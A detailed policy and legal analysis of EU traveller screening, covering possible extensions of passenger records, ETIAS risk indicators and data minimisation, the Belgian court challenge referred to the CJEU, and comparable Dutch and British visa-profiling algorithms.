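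EU governments are discussing whether to extend the passenger record rules to ships, trains and buses. The Danish presidency of the Council of the EU (2025) summarised their positions in September 2025. Several delegations preferred to get the existing rules working first. Most were open in principle to covering other kinds of transport, some called it a priority, and there were strong calls to ensure that any new measure was necessary. Statewatch reports that the presidency proposed a working group, which would start with sea travel and could also consider long-distance trains and buses and the automatic reading of car number plates. heise online's *Surveillance of travel routes* (January 2026) describes the goal as "transport-neutral" surveillance. The Commission planned a second evaluation of the PNR Directive for the summer of 2026, which could become the basis for a proposal.

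The same paper raised the use of travel data beyond law enforcement, for instance in border management and migration. The CJEU barred this because the present Directive's list of purposes is closed. A new law could add immigration control to the list, which would answer the purpose limitation objection but would not settle whether such a use is strictly necessary. The Court has held that even ordinary crime does not justify this degree of interference. Paragraph 290 sets out a further obstacle within the EU. Systematically checking whether passengers may enter a country has the same effect as a border check, and the treaty that abolished those checks between member states ranks above any directive.

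Other uses are already under discussion or in operation. Statewatch mentions a French proposal to search PNR data for benefit fraud. In the United Kingdom, officials used Home Office travel data to decide whether families had emigrated and should lose welfare payments, and almost half of the families first flagged were still living in the country. A missing return journey is a reasonable basis for further inquiries, but it is poor evidence that someone has moved abroad, because travel records have gaps and were never meant to prove where people live.

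Screening train and bus passengers would also raise the problem of collecting new data, because many people in Europe board without giving their name. Airlines already know who their passengers are, and the PNR Directive requires only data they hold.

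## ETIAS and its screening rules

Police units receive no booking records for a visitor who drives into the EU from Serbia or Turkey. ETIAS would cover that visitor, because everyone who travels without a visa would need permission, whatever the means of transport. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), which created the system, will require citizens of more than 60 countries, including Britons, Americans and Japanese, to apply online before a short stay. A computer will approve most of them within minutes. The EU has not yet switched the system on.

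*First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available* (Riehle, 2024) describes how responsibilities are divided in ETIAS. Frontex hosts the ETIAS Central Unit, which writes the risk indicators and checks the hits from automated screening. Thirty European countries each have a national unit, which decides the doubtful cases. The EU's agency for large IT systems, eu-LISA, develops and maintains the software. A Screening Board, with members from the national units, Frontex and the EU police agency Europol, advises on the profiling.

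### One application from form to decision

Suppose a nurse from Chicago wants to spend a week in Lisbon. She fills in the form that Article 17 prescribes, declares that her answers are true and pays €20. The system records the IP address she applied from, opens an application file and links it to any file from an earlier application.

Under Article 20, the system then looks up her identity, passport and contact details in earlier ETIAS applications and in the EU's police, visa, asylum and border databases, including the Entry/Exit System (EES), which logs when non-EU visitors arrive and leave. It also searches Europol's data and two Interpol databases, one of lost and stolen travel documents and one of documents linked to Interpol notices. These searches might show that her passport is stolen or that she overstayed on a previous trip.

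The ETIAS watchlist includes people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe "will commit" a terrorist or other serious offence, according to a summary of the law on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The software does ordinary list matching, but the list itself contains predictions about named people.

Finally, the system compares her age, nationality, home city, education and job with the risk indicators. If nothing matches, it issues the authorisation and no official looks at her file. In *Algorithmic immigration control*, Mohay (2025) therefore calls the procedure automated for positive decisions and semi-automated for hits.

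After a hit, the Central Unit has 12 hours to check whether the applicant's data really match. If the applicant only shares a name with a wanted person, the unit deletes the false match and the system can approve the application. The check does little for a harmless 24-year-old farm worker who fits a risk indicator. The worker's age and job do match the indicator, so only the national unit can clear the application.

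The national unit must refuse anyone whose passport is listed as stolen in the Schengen Information System, or who is under an entry ban recorded there. For other hits, it has to use judgement. Article 26 forbids it from deciding automatically based on a risk indicator and requires an individual assessment in every case. The unit may ask for documents or, exceptionally, an interview, and the process can take up to 30 days.

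If the unit has doubts about a traveller but not enough reason to refuse, it can issue the authorisation with a flag that recommends a closer check at the border.

Refused applicants can appeal, but they need to know why they were refused. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022), in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, read the Regulation as requiring the unit to state the ground for refusal but not to explain it. Someone told only that they pose an "illegal immigration risk" can hardly show that an indicator was wrong about them. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, an independent advisory body, addressed this in a guidance note announced in November 2025. Riehle reports in *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (2025) that the note covers clear reasons, access to the file and transparency where a decision relies on algorithmic profiling. The national units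 were still examining it at the time.

Under Article 54, the system keeps an approved applicant's file for as long as the authorisation is valid, which is three years unless the passport expires sooner, and a refused applicant's file for five years. Applicants may agree to up to three more years of storage after an authorisation expires, to make the next application easier. Police may search the files in cases of terrorism and serious crime. A shared repository holds the identity and passport data so that other authorities can identify people.

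Three years is six times as long as the CJEU allows for the records of airline passengers who are not under suspicion. The best defence of keeping the data that long is that the authorisation is still in force. Border guards must be able to verify it, and the authorities may want to revoke it if the passport is stolen or the holder becomes the subject of an alert. That justifies keeping identity and passport data, but not the nurse's level of education, which border guards don't need to verify her authorisation. The EU could delete the answers about education and occupation when an application is approved, but it could then no longer compare them with later overstays unless it kept them for a sample of travellers.

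### Which fields the profile uses

The screening rules may use only a small part of the form. The table lists each field with its permitted use in an indicator and its other uses.

| Field | May an indicator use it? | Identification, list matching or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Names, surname at birth, place and country of birth | No | Both |
| Date of birth | Yes, as an age range | Both |
| Sex and current nationality | Yes | Both |
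| Other nationalities | Yes | Both |
| Parents' first names | No | Identification, including links to earlier applications |
| Aliases and other names | No | Both |
| Passport type, number and issuing country | No | Both |
| Passport issue and expiry dates | No | Neither; the expiry date can end the authorisation early |
| Home address | City and country only | List matching |
| Email address and phone number | No | List matching, and contact with the applicant |
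| Education | Yes | Neither |
| Occupation, as a job group | Yes | Neither |
| Country of first stay | No | Neither; it helps determine which national unit handles a hit |
| Address of first stay (optional) | No | List matching |
| A minor's parent or guardian | No | List matching, and authority to apply |
| EU relative, where the applicant claims family status | No | Neither; lighter rules apply to such relatives |
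| Person applying on the applicant's behalf | No | List matching |
| Convictions, stays in conflict zones, orders to leave a country | No | Neither; a "yes" leads to manual review |
| IP address, recorded automatically | No | List matching |

Article 33 describes an indicator as a combination of data "including one or several of" the listed attributes, which could be read as allowing others. Article 20 largely rules out that reading because it limits the comparison to certain parts of the form, which do not include email addresses, phone numbers or travel plans.

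The form asks everyone for their education and job group solely to support profiling, while the authorities need the other attributes anyway to identify the applicant or search the lists. Dropping these two questions would not affect list matching. To defend them as strictly necessary, the Commission would have to show how much worse the indicators perform with only age, sex, nationality and residence.

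The application form could also ask its questions in two steps. The website would first compare the applicant's age, nationality and residence with the screening rules, and ask about work only if those details matched. The form already does something similar for criminal convictions, showing follow-up questions only to people who answer "yes".

The screening rules would be difficult to keep secret, because anyone could fill in trial forms and see which ages and cities prompt an extra question. Asking a random sample of other applicants the same question would make the rules harder to infer and would supply ordinary cases for comparison. But this method would not work for an indicator that starts from occupation alone, and it would make the form harder to test and explain.

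### How a statistic becomes an indicator

Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". Officials make the difficult decisions before the algorithm runs, when they choose which attributes it will compare.

The Commission begins by defining the risks in general terms. For this it may use:

- EES statistics showing that a group of travellers overstays, or is refused entry, at an abnormal rate
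- ETIAS statistics showing abnormal rates of refused applications in a group
- correlations between answers on the form and overstaying or refusal of entry
- evidence from member states about security threats, overstaying and refusals of entry
- information about disease outbreaks from member states, the World Health Organization and the EU's disease control agency

The Commission adopted its general definition of the risks in November 2021, as Derave and colleagues note. The EES was not yet running, so the definition cannot have drawn on its records. In a separate act, the Commission must specify the risks more precisely and review them at least every six months. The Central Unit then turns each specific risk into one or more indicators. It must assess each indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards. It must also consult the Screening Board before adopting, changing or deleting an indicator.

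Analysts can do this work from group totals, and the Regulation allows staff to consult ETIAS data for statistics only in a form that does not identify anyone. But to find out whether people in one job group overstay more often, a system must link each person's application to their border crossings before it can remove the names.

The statistics are also easy to misread. Article 33 sets no threshold for an "abnormal" rate. If 1% of all visitors overstay and 3% of some group do, the group's rate is three times the average, yet 97 in 100 of its members leave on time. In a group of 50 people, just two overstays produce a rate of 4%.

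Refusal statistics are worse evidence because they are circular in the same way as older passenger records. Once an indicator sends a group's applications to manual review, officers will probably refuse more of them than if the computer had approved them all. Nobody can check those refusals against later behaviour, because people who were kept out had no chance to overstay. Overstay records for flagged applicants whom officers approved are a better test, although they cover only the people the officers thought least risky.

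Security indicators will have to rely mainly on evidence from member states, because there are too few terrorists to produce useful statistics. For epidemics, Völkerrechtsblog's *The processing of health related data in the incoming European Travel Information* describes how the Central Unit combines news of outbreaks with attributes such as age range, sex and nationality. The application form contains no health questions, which spares applicants from disclosing sensitive data. It also doesn't ask where they have recently been, so an indicator could flag someone who lives in an affected city but has spent the past two months elsewhere.

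### One indicator and three applicants

Suppose the Commission finds that seasonal fruit pickers from an invented country, Norland, often overstay the permitted 90 days. The Central Unit can't include "fruit picker" in an indicator because the form lists only broad job groups. It chooses Norland nationality, age 20 to 29, residence in the town of Ebba, and work in agriculture.

Rosa is 24, picks fruit in Ebba and plans to stay in Spain through the winter without permission. She fits every part of the indicator, so her application goes to a national unit.

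Tom is 28, runs his family's dairy farm in Ebba, and wants to spend three days at a machinery fair in Hanover. The system flags him too, because his form lists the same nationality, age range, town and job group as Rosa's. He has to wait while an officer reviews his case.

Lena picks fruit beside Rosa and has the same plan, but she is 31. The system approves her within minutes.

Suppose that 2,000 applicants a year fit the indicator and 400 of them are fruit pickers. If 10% of the pickers and 1% of the others would overstay, the system correctly flags 56 people and wrongly flags 1,944. An indicator that used exact job titles would flag only the 400 pickers, of whom 40 would overstay and 360 would not. The coarse category therefore catches 16 more overstayers but also subjects 1,584 more people who would not overstay to review.

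In return, the millions of people who fit no indicator don't have to name their job or employer. Article 17 partly makes up for the coarse job categories by allowing the national unit to ask for the exact job title and employer during manual review. Tom's answer might clear him quickly. This is a sensible way to minimise data, but travellers like Tom wait for days because other people were asked less.

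Using an age range in the indicator does not reduce the data collected, because applicants already give their full date of birth on the form. The range prevents the Central Unit from targeting a single year of birth, but a wider range also matches more people. Extending this one to 34 would match Lena and many other farmers travelling to trade fairs.

### Nationality and home city as proxies

An indicator may not rely solely on sex or age. It may "in no circumstances" rely on information that reveals, among other things, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion or disability. The form has no question about race, but an indicator can still select people of one race through other attributes.

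The Guidance Board addressed this problem in its first guidance note, *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*. According to Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the note gives nationality and "country and city of residence" as examples of prohibited indicators, because they may act as proxies for colour, race or ethnic origin. It uses Detroit as an example, where about 80% of residents are Black. If applicants from Detroit had the same racial makeup as the city, an indicator aimed at Detroit would flag four Black people for every person of another race.

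Taken literally, that summary conflicts with Article 33, which expressly permits the use of nationality, country of residence and city of residence. The Board is advisory and cannot forbid what the Regulation allows. Its position is compatible with Article 33 if it objects to these attributes only when they act as proxies for race or ethnic origin, for instance when an indicator consists only of a city. Statewatch's short account does not make clear whether the Board meant this or something stricter.

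The narrower reading would still restrict the Central Unit considerably. In its 2022 judgment on passenger records, the CJEU interpreted the same phrase, "in no circumstances", as also covering indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The Court might well read Article 33 the same way. The Central Unit would then have to examine whom an indicator affects as well as which attributes it contains. Derave and colleagues think ETIAS could well have an adverse impact on certain groups of foreign travellers.

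The authorities need an applicant's nationality and address for other checks, so collecting less data would not solve this problem. It depends on whether the screening rules use those details. Minimisation also makes discrimination harder to detect. Because ETIAS holds no data on race, the Central Unit cannot count how many Black applicants an indicator flags, and would have to estimate the number from outside sources such as a city's census. Those estimates can be poor, because people who fly to Europe may differ from their neighbours.

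The Guidance Board has useful expertise for this work. According to Frontex, the Board's five members are Frontex's fundamental rights officer and representatives of the agency's consultative forum, the EDPS, the EDPB and FRA. They met in Warsaw in June 2025 to discuss the methodology of the screening rules and the criteria for assessing indicators in advance, according to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*. FRA reported that in April 2026 they discussed how to evaluate the rules before and after use. But the Board can only advise, and the Central Unit may adopt an indicator against its recommendation.

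### What eu-LISA has said about AI

Comparing an application with a written indicator does not require machine learning, but according to Statewatch, eu-LISA has announced that ETIAS will be allowed to use AI. Statewatch also cites an eu-LISA report under which AI tools could handle the entire decision to identify someone as a risk. Niovi Vavoula, an academic who studies EU border databases, has warned that "all options are open".

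A "decision" here could mean flagging an applicant or refusing one. ETIAS will flag applicants automatically with or without AI. Refusal is different because Article 26 requires the national unit to assess each person who fits a risk indicator. An AI tool could draft that assessment, but an officer who merely approved the draft would hardly have assessed the applicant individually. Statewatch also argues that the passenger-records judgment rules out using AI to identify risk criteria, which is a broad reading in the dispute about self-learning systems.

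The possible uses also differ in how much personal data they need. Software that looks for patterns in anonymous group totals needs no new data about individuals. A model that ranks flagged applications by urgency would probably be trained on old files and officers' decisions on them, which would give eu-LISA a reason to want longer storage. Its rankings would also reflect whom officers refused in the past rather than who overstays. Until eu-LISA specifies the task, nobody can judge whether the data would be necessary for it.

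### An unfinished assessment and no start date

EU law requires an authority to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it begins high-risk processing. The authority must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out how it will reduce the risks. For ETIAS, the assessment could lead to limits on which staff see the answers and what data the Central Unit uses to test an indicator, but it cannot lead to a question being removed from the form, because the Regulation prescribes the questions.

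In a report published on 31 March 2026, which Statewatch quotes, Frontex said the risk of not having developed the assessment and other data protection documents had "increased since the previous reporting periods". It blamed "the persistence of legal uncertainty on a significant number of data protection issues", because the Commission had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. The Commission did not reply when Statewatch asked about the guidance.

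The report covers April to September 2025, so Frontex may have made progress since. The missing assessment was not yet a breach, because ETIAS was not processing applications. But the order of work is troubling, because eu-LISA may have built most of the software by the time Frontex finishes the assessment, and changes will then cost much more than they would have at the design stage.

The Regulation itself creates some of the uncertainty. National units mostly work under the GDPR, but Mohay points out that the Law Enforcement Directive applies when competent authorities assess applications to prevent terrorism or serious crime. An officer who reviews one applicant for both overstaying and terrorism may therefore have to apply two laws to the same file. Mohay finds that the system lacks certain safeguards, which may endanger applicants' privacy and their right to an effective remedy. A Belgian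 case now before the CJEU, C-846/25, challenges the breadth of the security purpose.

The EU had planned to launch ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. In July, Klurman's *EU delays ETIAS 'visa' system, again* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that eu-LISA no longer considered this feasible. The EU postponed the launch indefinitely on 11 August, and eu-LISA's management board was due to discuss a revised plan in September, according to Corry's *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (2026). On 14 October there was still no date, and Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) considered a start before 2027 unlikely. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* expects a six-month transition after launch, during which border guards would not turn people away for lacking an authorisation.

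The immediate cause of the delay is the EES, which came into full operation on 10 April 2026 and brought software faults and long queues. ETIAS needs EES records both to check individual applicants and to build indicators. The Connexion reports that border posts could suspend the recording or checking of biometric data at busy times. If a post also fails to record a departure, a visitor who went home on time will look like an overstayer. If this happens more often at airports that serve particular countries, their citizens will appear to overstay at an abnormal rate, and the Central Unit could write an indicator that reflects airport queues rather than actual overstaying.

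## The court challenge to ETIAS

In October 2024 the Ligue des droits humains, whose case against Belgium's passenger data law led to the 2022 judgment, asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the law of 29 March 2024, which set up the country's national ETIAS unit. Most of its objections were to the EU regulation behind that law, and a Belgian court cannot annul an EU regulation.

### The Ligue's complaints

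The Cour constitutionnelle recorded the Ligue's complaints in judgment 162/2025 of 4 December 2025. The Ligue argued that ETIAS applicants must supply more data than visa applicants, and that this suggested a breach of data minimisation. It said that some fields had no link to the system's aims, and that the Europol data ETIAS consults went beyond what was strictly necessary. It also said that the screening rules involve artificial intelligence, so the criteria would not be set in advance and applicants might never learn them. More generally, it objected that the Regulation mixes security with border management and leaves the word "risk" too vague.

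The complaint about AI depends on whether the ETIAS algorithm uses it, which is disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Fundamental Rights at the Digital Border* (2022) reports that Frontex told researchers in Brussels that the algorithm involved no AI and was better described as "filtering queries". The European Parliament's research service had cited the same algorithm as a prime example of AI at the border. But Article 33 requires the Central Unit to adopt each risk indicator before the software applies it, so the criteria should exist in advance even if AI helps to find them, though applicants may not be able to see them.

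The judgment does not record which fields the Ligue considered unconnected to the system's aims. openDemocracy's *The latest personal data grab* had earlier gone through the form and picked out several:

- Parents' first names, because the date of birth and passport details already tell apart two people with the same name.
- Education, because officials may assume that people with less schooling are more likely to stay illegally.
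- Stays in conflict zones, because fighting has affected large parts of some visa-free countries.
- Criminal convictions, because another country may punish conduct that EU law protects, such as membership of a political group.

Only some of these objections concern relevance. A conviction for a serious offence is clearly relevant to security, and the objection is that some convictions are unreliable or unjust. Parents' names can help link two applications when someone has changed both surname and passport, although the gain may be small. Education is the hardest to defend, because ETIAS uses it only for profiling.

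### The visa form and the ETIAS form

Anyone can check the comparison with visas against two public lists. The standard Schengen visa form, as in the Belgian Embassy in Malaysia's *Application for Schengen Visa* (2024), has 33 numbered fields. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* lists the data for an ETIAS application. Both include names, birth details, nationality, sex, passport details and contact details, so the table shows only the main differences.

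| Subject | Schengen visa | ETIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | National identity number, nationality at birth, photograph and usually fingerprints | Aliases and other names |
| Family | Civil status | Parents' first names |
| Education | Name and address of the school or university, for students | Level of education, for everyone |
| Work | Occupation, and the employer's name, address and telephone number | Job group; exact job and employer only if an officer asks during manual review |
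| Trip | Purpose, main destination, dates, number of entries, host or hotel | Country of first stay; address optional |
| Money | Who pays, and by what means | Nothing |
| Past conduct | No question about crime or expulsion | Certain convictions, stays in conflict zones, orders to leave a country |
| Device | Nothing | IP address |

The visa form requires more information overall than ETIAS, so the Ligue is wrong to claim that the ETIAS list is broader. But ETIAS does collect seven things that the visa form does not: aliases, parents' first names, level of education, convictions, stays in conflict zones, orders to leave and the IP address. openDemocracy goes further than the Ligue and argues that the visa rules require "very substantially less documentation than ETIAS". This is hard to believe, because visa applicants must name their host and show how they will pay for the trip.

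Leaving fingerprints out of ETIAS also reduces data collection less than it seems. As openDemocracy notes, visa-free travellers give four fingerprints and a facial image to the Entry/Exit System when they reach the border.

Each of the seven extra items on the ETIAS form needs its own justification, so the form is not minimal merely because the visa form is longer. Consulates assess visa applicants, who come from countries whose citizens the EU trusts less, without asking all of them for their level of education. This suggests that officials can judge the risk of overstaying without that information, which helps the Ligue's case.

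The EU could reply that consular staff see bank statements and invitations, while ETIAS has to approve most people within minutes based on a few answers. Asking about education might then be a simple substitute for a much more intrusive file. This is a fair reply, but the EU would need evidence that education adds anything to the other answers.

### What the Belgian court sent to Luxembourg

The Belgian government replied, according to the Cour constitutionnelle's summary, that the complaints were really about the EU regulation, that the court had no power over it, and that there was therefore no reason to send the CJEU a question. The summarised reply does not include a defence of the individual fields.

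The court agreed about the list of fields, holding in paragraph B.17.2 that it could not rule directly on an EU regulation. It declared the challenge inadmissible as far as it concerned Article 17(2), the screening rules in Article 33 and several definitions. For that reason it also declined to refer a question about Article 17, and it did not decide whether the form collects too much data.

The Ligue also complained that the Belgian law did not define precisely enough the purpose for which national officers process applicants' data when they assess risk. The law uses the definition of "security risk" in Article 3 of the ETIAS Regulation, so if the purpose is too vague, the fault lies in the EU text (B.26.4). A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must refer a doubt about the validity of EU law to the CJEU when its case depends on the answer. The Belgian court therefore asked the CJEU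 whether the definition is valid.

The two provisions are less distinct than they appear. When the Cour constitutionnelle considered police access to ETIAS, it relied on Article 17 to show that legislation had fixed the categories of data (B.31.7). Belgian law thus depends on the EU's list of fields much as it depends on the EU's definition of risk. The court might have found it harder to refuse a reference if the Ligue had challenged the national unit's use of education data instead of the EU list itself.

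*Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the official English wording of the question, which the CJEU received on 17 December 2025. Under Article 3(1)(6) of the Regulation, an applicant is a security risk if a member state might face "a threat to public policy, internal security or international relations". The Belgian court asks whether this definition infringes Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects personal data, read together with Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, because the purpose of the processing "is not specified with sufficient precision".

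Article 5(1)(b) is the purpose limitation rule. Data minimisation is in Article 5(1)(c), which is not part of the question referred. *Case C-846/25*, the case page of the European criminal law journal eucrim, lists minimisation, the visa comparison, Europol data and AI under the subject matter, as if the Belgian court had referred them all. The court referred only the definition and dismissed the rest of the action.

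The court also dismissed some complaints about the amount of data in circulation. It found it clear enough which databases officers may consult, because the law names the databases or makes them identifiable. It also allowed the intelligence services to keep ETIAS data for longer than a month if the data are still needed for a specific investigation, even a non-criminal one.

### Why a vague purpose weakens minimisation

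Whether a field is relevant or necessary depends on its purpose. For the question about occupation, this depends heavily on how risk is defined.

Suppose first that "security risk" meant only the risk that an applicant will commit a terrorist or other serious offence. To justify asking about occupation, the Commission would have to show that some job group, combined with other attributes, is more common among such offenders than among ordinary visitors. Analysts could check this against past cases, count the applicants wrongly flagged, and find out how many of the same offenders a police database search would have caught. For terrorism, the occupation question would probably fail this test because there are so few past cases. It might do better for drug smuggling, if couriers tend to come from particular trades.

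The actual definition makes the Commission's task much easier. A journalist whose articles infuriate a foreign government might be considered a threat to a member state's relations with that government. A port worker coming to support a blockade might be considered a threat to public policy, and an engineer at a foreign arms company a threat to internal security. Article 33 forbids indicators based on political opinions or trade union membership, which rules out some crude profiles. Even so, it is hard to think of a job, education or home address that could never be relevant to one of these aims.

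The wide definition also undermines the necessity test. To decide whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective, a court has to know what counts as success. Arrests for drug smuggling can be counted, but there is no obvious way to count the diplomatic problems that a form has prevented. In comments on the ETIAS risk definitions, the EDPS (2021) asked for indicators that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible. Nobody can count those errors without first deciding what the indicators are meant to detect.

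The legislature was more precise elsewhere in the same article. Points 15 and 16 define terrorist and serious criminal offences by reference to other EU laws, and police may search ETIAS files only in connection with those offences. The Regulation therefore sets a narrower purpose for a police search in a particular case than for the security screening of every applicant.

A reasonable defence of the broad wording is that it closely follows a long-standing condition for entering the Schengen area, which openDemocracy also describes, that a visitor must not be a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. Border guards already apply that condition, so a pre-travel check that ignored it would approve people whom the guards then had to turn away. But a guard applies it to one traveller, on known facts, while in ETIAS the same phrase also has to justify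 collecting data from millions of people about whom the authorities know nothing suspicious.

### Does Article 33 make the purpose precise enough?

The Cour constitutionnelle itself set out the best argument against the Ligue. In paragraph B.26.3 it pointed out that Article 33 obliges the Commission to define the risks further and to specify those on which the Central Unit bases its indicators. The article also sets conditions for the indicators. The broad definition therefore does not give the authorities unlimited discretion. The court added that the European Court of Human Rights accepts less clarity in laws on national security than in other laws.

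How far this helps depends on what the Commission has specified. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission's general decision mainly describes a method, in which the Central Unit looks for groups with abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal, and member states describe particular security threats, including their frequency and trends. According to Parltrack, analysis first produces the characteristics of groups of travellers, and interpreting these characteristics then identifies the specific risks.

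This is unobjectionable for overstaying, because everyone knows beforehand what an overstay is. But for security it comes close to reversing purpose limitation, which requires the purpose to be set before data is collected. An analyst who starts with a broad idea of danger and uses travellers' characteristics to identify specific risks is partly choosing the purpose after collection. Member states' descriptions of real threats reduce this problem if they are specific.

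Article 33 also covers only the screening rules. A match in a police database may send an applicant to a national unit, where the officer applies the broad definition directly. Article 4 requires factual indications that the person's presence would pose a security risk, so a bare suspicion is not enough, but the officer still has to decide what counts as a security risk.

The Ligue can also draw on case law cited by the Cour constitutionnelle, under which a law that permits an interference with privacy must itself define the extent of that interference (B.23.2). The Regulation arguably fails that test if it needs later Commission acts to become precise. The counterargument is that legislatures may delegate details once they have settled the essentials, so the CJEU will have to decide whether the meaning of "security risk" is a detail. It seems closer to an essential, since the whole security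 assessment depends on it.

Scholars had made a related criticism long before the Belgian judgment. Three days after the CJEU ruled on passenger records in 2022, Verfassungsblog argued that ETIAS could not pass the strict necessity test, partly because the Regulation does not adequately justify collecting each category of data. This last point is the most persuasive part of the critique. It goes further than the question now before the CJEU, because a precise definition of security risk would still not explain why the form includes education.

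Verfassungsblog also objected to collecting data from all visa-free travellers without an objective link to a risk. That objection is weaker, because the 2022 judgment accepted screening everyone on flights into and out of the EU. On storage, the blog cited the Commission's 2016 feasibility study, which warned that a risk assessment loses relevance as a person's situation changes. It added that the Commission proposed ETIAS without an impact assessment, although the EDPS and a parliamentary committee had recommended one. That omission could matter if the CJEU ever reviews the list of fields. In *Schecke*, the court struck down the farm subsidy rules because the legislature had not considered a less intrusive version.

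### What each possible ruling would change

If the CJEU finds the definition precise enough, the Belgian court will dismiss what remains of the case and ETIAS can start with its current rules. The Commission could then defend a field by citing any of the threats in the definition. The ruling would make it much harder to prove that a field is unnecessary, though it would not establish that each one is necessary.

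The CJEU could instead uphold the definition and interpret it narrowly. It did this with the PNR Directive in 2022, when it limited the key measures rather than scrapping the law, according to the campaign group Access Now in Scoop's *In A Bittersweet Ruling, EU Court Of Justice Allows EU-wide Border Surveillance*. The judges might confine "security risk" to terrorism and serious crime, or require a serious threat supported by facts about the applicant. The first reading would strain the text, since "international relations" plainly covers more than crime, but the PNR judgment strained the directive's text too. A narrow interpretation seems the most likely outcome. The Central Unit would then have to drop any indicator aimed at a wider risk, and national units could no longer refuse people on that basis, but applicants would still fill in the same form.

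A ruling that the definition is invalid would have the largest effect. National units would lose the legal basis for security assessments that depend on it, and the EU legislature would have to write a new definition. The CJEU could keep the old one in force in the meantime, as it did with the rules on identity-card fingerprints. The Belgian court would then have to decide what remains of the Belgian articles on risk assessment.

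Even this would not remove any question from the form, because occupation and education also serve to predict overstaying, and the CJEU has not been asked about "illegal immigration risk". The Regulation defines that term as the risk that a traveller does not meet the entry conditions, one of which is that the traveller is not a threat to public policy or international relations. Unless the legislature or the CJEU deals with this overlap, the vague wording could still apply through the definition of illegal immigration risk.

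A challenge to the form itself would probably have to come from an applicant. If the Belgian unit refuses an application, the applicant can appeal to Belgium's immigration court, the Conseil du contentieux des étrangers, and ask it to refer Article 17 to the CJEU. No applicant can do this until ETIAS is running.

In June 2026 the *Overview of CJEU judgments and pending cases* (2026), from the Centre for Migration Law at Radboud University, still listed C-846/25 as pending, with no opinion from an Advocate General, the adviser who often proposes a solution before the judges rule. No opinion or judgment appears to have followed. The Court received the Belgian questions about passenger records in 2019 and answered them in 2022. At a similar pace, it would rule on ETIAS in 2028.

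## Scoring visa applicants in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

ETIAS has not yet screened anyone, so nobody can say how its indicators will affect real travellers. But the Dutch and British governments have used software to sort visa applicants by risk. Both systems relied on only a few facts about each applicant, and critics called them discriminatory.

### The Dutch profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry received about 728,000 applications for short-stay Schengen visas in 2024. An algorithm recommends how closely staff should examine each one. The ministry calls this "information-supported decision-making", or IOB after the Dutch name. The practice became widely known in 2023 through an investigation by the newspaper NRC and a journalism collective. Lighthouse Reports' *Whistleblower reveals Netherlands’ use of secret and potentially illegal algorithm* dates the profiling to 2015,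 while the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision* entry gives 2017 as the start.

The software first searches the ministry's records for the applicant and any sponsor, such as a host or employer. Some of these records come from the border police, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate. This part is ordinary list matching. The software then compares the application with a set of profiles, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) describes in a factsheet for applicants. The profiles draw on nine characteristics:

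- main purpose of travel
- place of application
- nationality
- gender
- age group
- civil status
- job
- whether the applicant has had a visa refused before
- whether the search of migration records produced a match

Analysts derive the profiles from all visa applications of the past five years, supplemented by information from the migration authorities, including whether visa recipients later applied for asylum. Each profile must be based on at least 200 applications and combine several characteristics. Lighthouse Reports gives two examples: Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 who applied for a tourist visa.

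A profile works as a simple if-then rule and does not rewrite itself, so it would comply with the CJEU's ban on self-learning systems if that ban covered visas. A profile can also count in an applicant's favour. The ministry's factsheet gives the example of Fred, an invented applicant who fits a profile of people whose applications caused no problems, although the records show that he once overstayed. An officer interviews him about the overstay and gives him the visa.

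Applicants the system rates as high risk go onto an "intensive track", which can mean extensive investigation and months of delay. As of March 2023, the ministry rejected 33% of applications on this track and 3.5% of those on the normal one. This gap could arise because the profiles are good at finding people who don't meet the visa requirements, because officers find more faults in files they examine more closely, or because officers trust the high-risk rating.

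A large share of applicants were probably on the intensive track. The ministry's annual report on consular services, *Staat van het Consulaire 2025*, gives an approval rate of about 84.5% for 2024. If the 2023 rejection rates still applied and there were only two tracks, about four in ten applicants were on the intensive one.

The ministry's own data protection officer, who checks whether its use of data is legal, had been warning it since at least 2021. The officer advised it to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly by nationality and treating them unequally as a result. Kati Piri, a member of parliament, called the practice "downright shocking" and said that Dutch citizens with a migration background struggled to get visas for relatives who wanted to visit them.

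Officials replied that the algorithm helps centralise the work and reduces the bias of individual caseworkers. They said three outside experts had found the use of nationality proportionate and not discriminatory. The ministry stresses that a profile is never a ground for refusal, that an officer always decides, and that applicants can object to profiling by email.

The point about caseworkers is reasonable, because officers without an algorithm also have hunches about nationalities, which nobody can audit. But outsiders cannot properly audit the algorithm either, because the ministry lists its data protection impact assessment in the register as not public and its human rights assessment as still to follow. The ministry also calls the algorithm's impact on applicants "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with months of delay.

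In May 2023 the Dutch data protection authority summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). The register still listed the system as in use in March 2025, and the September 2025 consular report said it made assessments more careful and objective.

### The British traffic lights

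The Home Office's "streaming tool" gave each visa applicant a green, yellow or red rating, which influenced how staff handled the application (EPIC, *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm*, 2020). According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the government had used the tool on every application for years.

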